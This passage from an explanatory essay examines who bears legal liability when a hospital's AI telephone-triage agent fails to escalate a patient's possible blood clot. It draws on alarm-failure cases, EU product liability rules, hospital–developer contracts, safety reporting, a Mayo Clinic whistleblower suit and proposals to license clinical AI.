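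As a result, no oxygen alarm was running that night. The surgeon found the patient unresponsive at about 10:30 a.m., and the patient suffered brain damage. His family settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then continued the case against Cerner. The trial judge decided in Cerner's favor, partly because the family's experts had not ruled out other causes.

The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. Under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and anyone whose negligence was one of them can be liable. To shift all the blame to the hospital, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence hadn't contributed "in the slightest degree". The majority also thought a jury could find that the screen design fell short of industry standards and that Cerner had notice of the danger from a similar complaint in 2009.

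The ruling isn't binding precedent, and it sent the case to trial without finding Cerner negligent, but it still helps Ruth. Suppose the hospital had set its nurse line to open on Wednesday, while the developer's screen showed it as "active" on Tuesday. Ruth could sue both the hospital and the developer without proving which mistake mattered more, but she would need a record of the settings and the screen as well as the message. A default can also cause problems when the hospital hasn't set anything. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority lists a manufacturer's battery-saving default among the equipment failures in its reports on monitored patients.

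### The nurse does nothing

If a nurse opens the alert at 10:05 and phones nobody, Ruth has her strongest claim against the nurse, and through the nurse against the hospital. *Nurse's inaction leads to wrongful death lawsuit for hospital* describes a case in which a nurse did not tell a physician that a patient's vomit had changed. An appeals court held that the change created a legal duty to call the physician, and that the evidence supported the jury's verdict against the hospital. Ruth's lawyer would argue that an alert about a possible clot creates a similar duty.

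Missing records can also hurt the defence. *sleep apnea alarm disabled "pt died"*, a nurses' forum post and so a weak source, summarises an appeal in which the monitoring notes for the day in question had disappeared. The nurses testified that they had heard no alarm, but the missing notes damaged their credibility, and the court upheld a finding of negligence.

A hospital can also face trial over an alarm that staff left off. ECRI's *Falls* (2013) reports on an 86-year-old New Jersey patient who fell from a bed whose alarm staff had not activated. Staff testified that they often turned these alarms off, but an appeals court left it to a jury to decide whether the hospital had breached its duty.

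Many alarm deaths appear only in regulators' files. The Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011) reproduces a newspaper's summary of state records on Madeline Warner, a 77-year-old hospital patient. For about 75 minutes, nurses failed to respond to an alarm warning that her heart monitor's battery was low. The battery died, so no crisis alarm sounded when her heart failed. The Coroners Court of New South Wales' *Inquest into the death of Simone O'Donnell* found that ward nurses failed to respond to a long heart-monitor alarm. The inquest did not decide who should pay, and neither did the inquests into deaths on camera-monitored wards.

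Ruth's nurse might have a good explanation. If she had 20 alerts that hour and each took six minutes, she had two hours of work to do in one. The hospital's negligence would then be easier to prove than hers. The developer has a strong defence because its software detected the problem and delivered the alert. Ruth could still argue that a message reading only "review transcript" was a poor warning about a blood clot.

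The hospital is vicariously liable only if it employs or controls the nurse. If the developer or a staffing agency employs her, that company may have to pay instead. Ruth may not know who employed the nurse until she sees the contract.

### The nurse declines the alert

Mello and Guha point out that a claimant has to prove that a clinician's decision to follow or reject the software was unreasonable, so a nurse isn't negligent just because she was wrong. Suppose the nurse phoned Ruth, asked about swelling and breathlessness, and recorded both answers before declining the alert. Experts might disagree about whether she should still have arranged a scan. If she instead had the transcript open for eight seconds and typed "muscle pain", they would probably agree that her decision was unreasonable.

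Repeated false alarms make the standard harder to define. AHRQ PSNet describes a man whose heart monitor kept sounding overnight. His nurse checked him several times and found him well each time. A court would have to decide when a competent nurse could stop checking, and whether this nurse should have had someone inspect the monitor first.

Following the software can also lead to a malpractice claim. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha discuss, physicians accepted a program's "normal" result for a young adult with a family history of heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The court let the claim go to trial on the argument that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. A right to override would protect Ruth's nurse from her employer, but not from a malpractice claim by Ruth.

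The hospital would be vicariously liable for a nurse's negligent override, and directly liable if it pressed nurses to close cases too quickly to read them. To hold the developer liable, Ruth would need evidence that its screen misled the nurse, perhaps by leaving out the hip replacement, because the alert itself was correct. Mello advises hospitals to record the software's inputs, outputs and version, and the clinician's reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice. These records would protect a nurse who had taken proper care, and would help Ruth's case if the nurse had not.

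### If Ruth lived in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, would make the first failure easier to prove. It treats software as a product, even when it runs on the supplier's servers. Ruth would not have to prove that the developer was negligent, but she would still have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence and presume that the agent was defective if the developer refused. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made either one excessively difficult to prove and Ruth showed that it was likely.

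These rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, so they won't cover every agent already in use. Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a missed patient doesn't automatically prove a defect. The directive would help Ruth much less with the third and fourth failures. National law still governs negligence claims against a nurse or hospital.

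### How contracts move the cost

The hospital and the developer can agree in advance which of them will pay. They can do this with an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses, or a disclaimer, which denies responsibility for certain errors. Many contracts also cap the amount one side can recover from the other.

Suppose a jury awards Ruth $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the hospital. If state law lets her collect everything from the hospital, the hospital might recover $1.2 million from the developer. If their contract caps the developer's liability at $300,000, the hospital would pay $1.7 million. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer for the whole loss, it would pay all $2 million.

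Ruth didn't sign that contract, so it generally can't cancel her claim, though it may weaken it. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly because the licensing agreement gave physicians the final decision. A "clinician remains responsible" clause makes some sense when a physician reads the result, but little in the first failure in Ruth's case, where no clinician saw the call and the agent in effect made the final decision by moving on to the next question. A court might still enforce the clause between the two companies.

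Mello and Guha recommend contracts in which developers pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. These can overlap. If the agent missed Ruth's clot because the hospital had shortened its list of follow-up questions, each side could argue that the other should pay. The contract should explicitly cover shared mistakes and guarantee the hospital access to the logs. It should also require the developer to carry insurance, because a bankrupt start-up could not pay an indemnity. Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market, so many could probably have negotiated such terms. Mello adds that hospitals should bargain to exclude disclaimers in the developer's standard terms of use.

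### Accountability without control

Older alarm cases partly support National Nurses United's fear that staff will take the blame for failures they can't prevent. In one Maryland case, a patient went into cardiac arrest while his nurse was off the unit. Staff outside his room couldn't hear the alarm because someone had set the volume too low. Nobody was assigned to watch the central monitor, and disciplining the absent nurse would not have fixed either problem.

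In a more mixed case at Tobey Hospital in Massachusetts, state investigators found that a nurse whose patient died had a "challenging" workload but did not "clearly ask for help when she needed it" (Kowalczyk, 2011). Both the nurse and the hospital could have acted differently.

Those who want a licensed human to remain accountable argue that a board can question a nurse, suspend her or take away her licence, none of which would mean anything to software. A person who expects to explain a decision may also make it more carefully. This is a good argument for holding the nurse responsible when she reads the alert and declines it without a proper check. It is weaker when she has 20 alerts at once, and it fails when she never learns that Ruth reported a sore calf. In that case, the accountable human should be whoever approved the agent and can switch it off, such as the chief nursing officer.

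### Reporting missed alerts

Lawsuits take years, which is too slow to protect the next patient, so hospitals also need a way to report failures. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety in April 2013. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was almost certainly higher. From 2014 the Commission required hospitals to treat alarms as a safety priority, and later to set policies on who may change an alarm and who must respond.

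Those rules dealt mainly with alarms that sounded too often or that nobody answered. They were less useful for missed escalations, which produce no alarm. To find them, a hospital could automatically check after every emergency admission whether the agent had spoken to the patient in the previous 30 days.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after introducing them and report safety events confidentially, so that other hospitals can learn from those events. The two organisations planned to add playbooks and a voluntary certification programme.

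Hospitals don't have to follow the guidance, but ignoring it could still count against them in court. In *Lowe*, the family's experts relied on voluntary usability standards, and the appeals court let a jury use them to judge Cerner's design. Ruth's lawyer could use the 2025 guidance similarly, as evidence that a competent hospital would have been checking its agent. Confidential reports are harder to use in court, since federal law generally protects those made to registered patient safety organisations. That protection doesn't normally cover the original call recording or the event log.

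### The Mayo Clinic lawsuit

Internal checks are useful only if staff can report bad results without losing their jobs. Traci Tamiko Eto, a former research director at the Mayo Clinic, sued the clinic on July 6, 2026, alleging that it retaliated against her for raising such concerns. No court has ruled on her allegations.

According to Digital Health Insights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic's AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026), Eto alleges that a team studying an AI assistant called MAYA exaggerated its abilities and deleted unfavourable results. According to her complaint, ten other whistleblower reports allege that people working on the study tried to hide a 67% error rate. She also says an administrator told her that fixing the problem would take "political capital" he wasn't prepared to use.

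Mayo declined to comment on the case but told MPR News that it is committed to developing AI responsibly and that its research follows the law (*Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI*, 2026). It has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Paubox's *Mayo Clinic sued over AI privacy concerns*, which cites a local newspaper.

The 67% figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because the published accounts don't define an error or give the number of cases the team tested. They also don't describe MAYA as an AI nurse. Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* reports that Eto is suing under the anti-retaliation parts of three federal laws. She could therefore win or lose without the court deciding whether MAYA was unsafe.

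One of those laws, the False Claims Act, punishes fraud against the government and protects employees who report it. It may apply because Mayo must confirm, when it receives federal grants, that it follows federal research rules. Hospital staff who discovered that an AI nurse's test results had been suppressed might have similar protection if the hospital had made false statements to the government about the research. A patient like Ruth may also need deleted results to prove that a hospital knew its agent was failing to catch some patients.

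### Licensing the software

Some policymakers want to license clinical AI that works without a human's approval, much as states license nurses and physicians. The software might have to pass an examination, work under supervision at first and stay within a defined set of tasks. The Idaho and Iowa bills mentioned earlier were attempts at such licensing.

The FDA doesn't supervise how an AI agent treats patients at each hospital, but a licensing board could. An opinion piece on the website of Penn LDI (2026), a health policy institute, argues that the FDA's approval process is unfit for autonomous clinical AI because the process was built for products that don't change. This is overstated, since the FDA can now approve planned updates in advance.

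Penn LDI's example is a Utah pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic evaluates patients and recommends renewals for nearly 200 drugs. The state planned to phase out physicians' review of each case. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only after its launch. A licensing law could have required the board's approval before the pilot began.

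The debate over regulating telephone triage predates AI. Katz, in *Medical Call Centers Performing Telephone Triage*, called for regulation as health plans expanded. A licence for an AI agent could require regular audits of calls the agent didn't escalate, reports of patients it missed and enough insurance to pay for the harm. The licensing board could also suspend every copy of a faulty agent at once. That would protect patients, but hospitals that relied on the agent for thousands of calls a day would need nurses ready to take over.

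Besides an examination, the board would have to check live calls, and again after major updates. It would also have to make the company responsible, since the threat of losing a licence can't make software more careful.

Licensing could also change lawsuits. The developer in *Sampson* escaped the ordinary negligence claim partly because it wasn't a "healthcare provider" under state law. A licence might make a developer one, which could let Ruth sue it for malpractice. But it might also bring the developer under state limits on malpractice damages, so a legislature should decide that question explicitly. A licence makes most sense for an agent that can end Ruth's call without human review. For software that only alerts a nurse, hospitals would probably do more good by spending the licensing money on nurses to answer the alerts.
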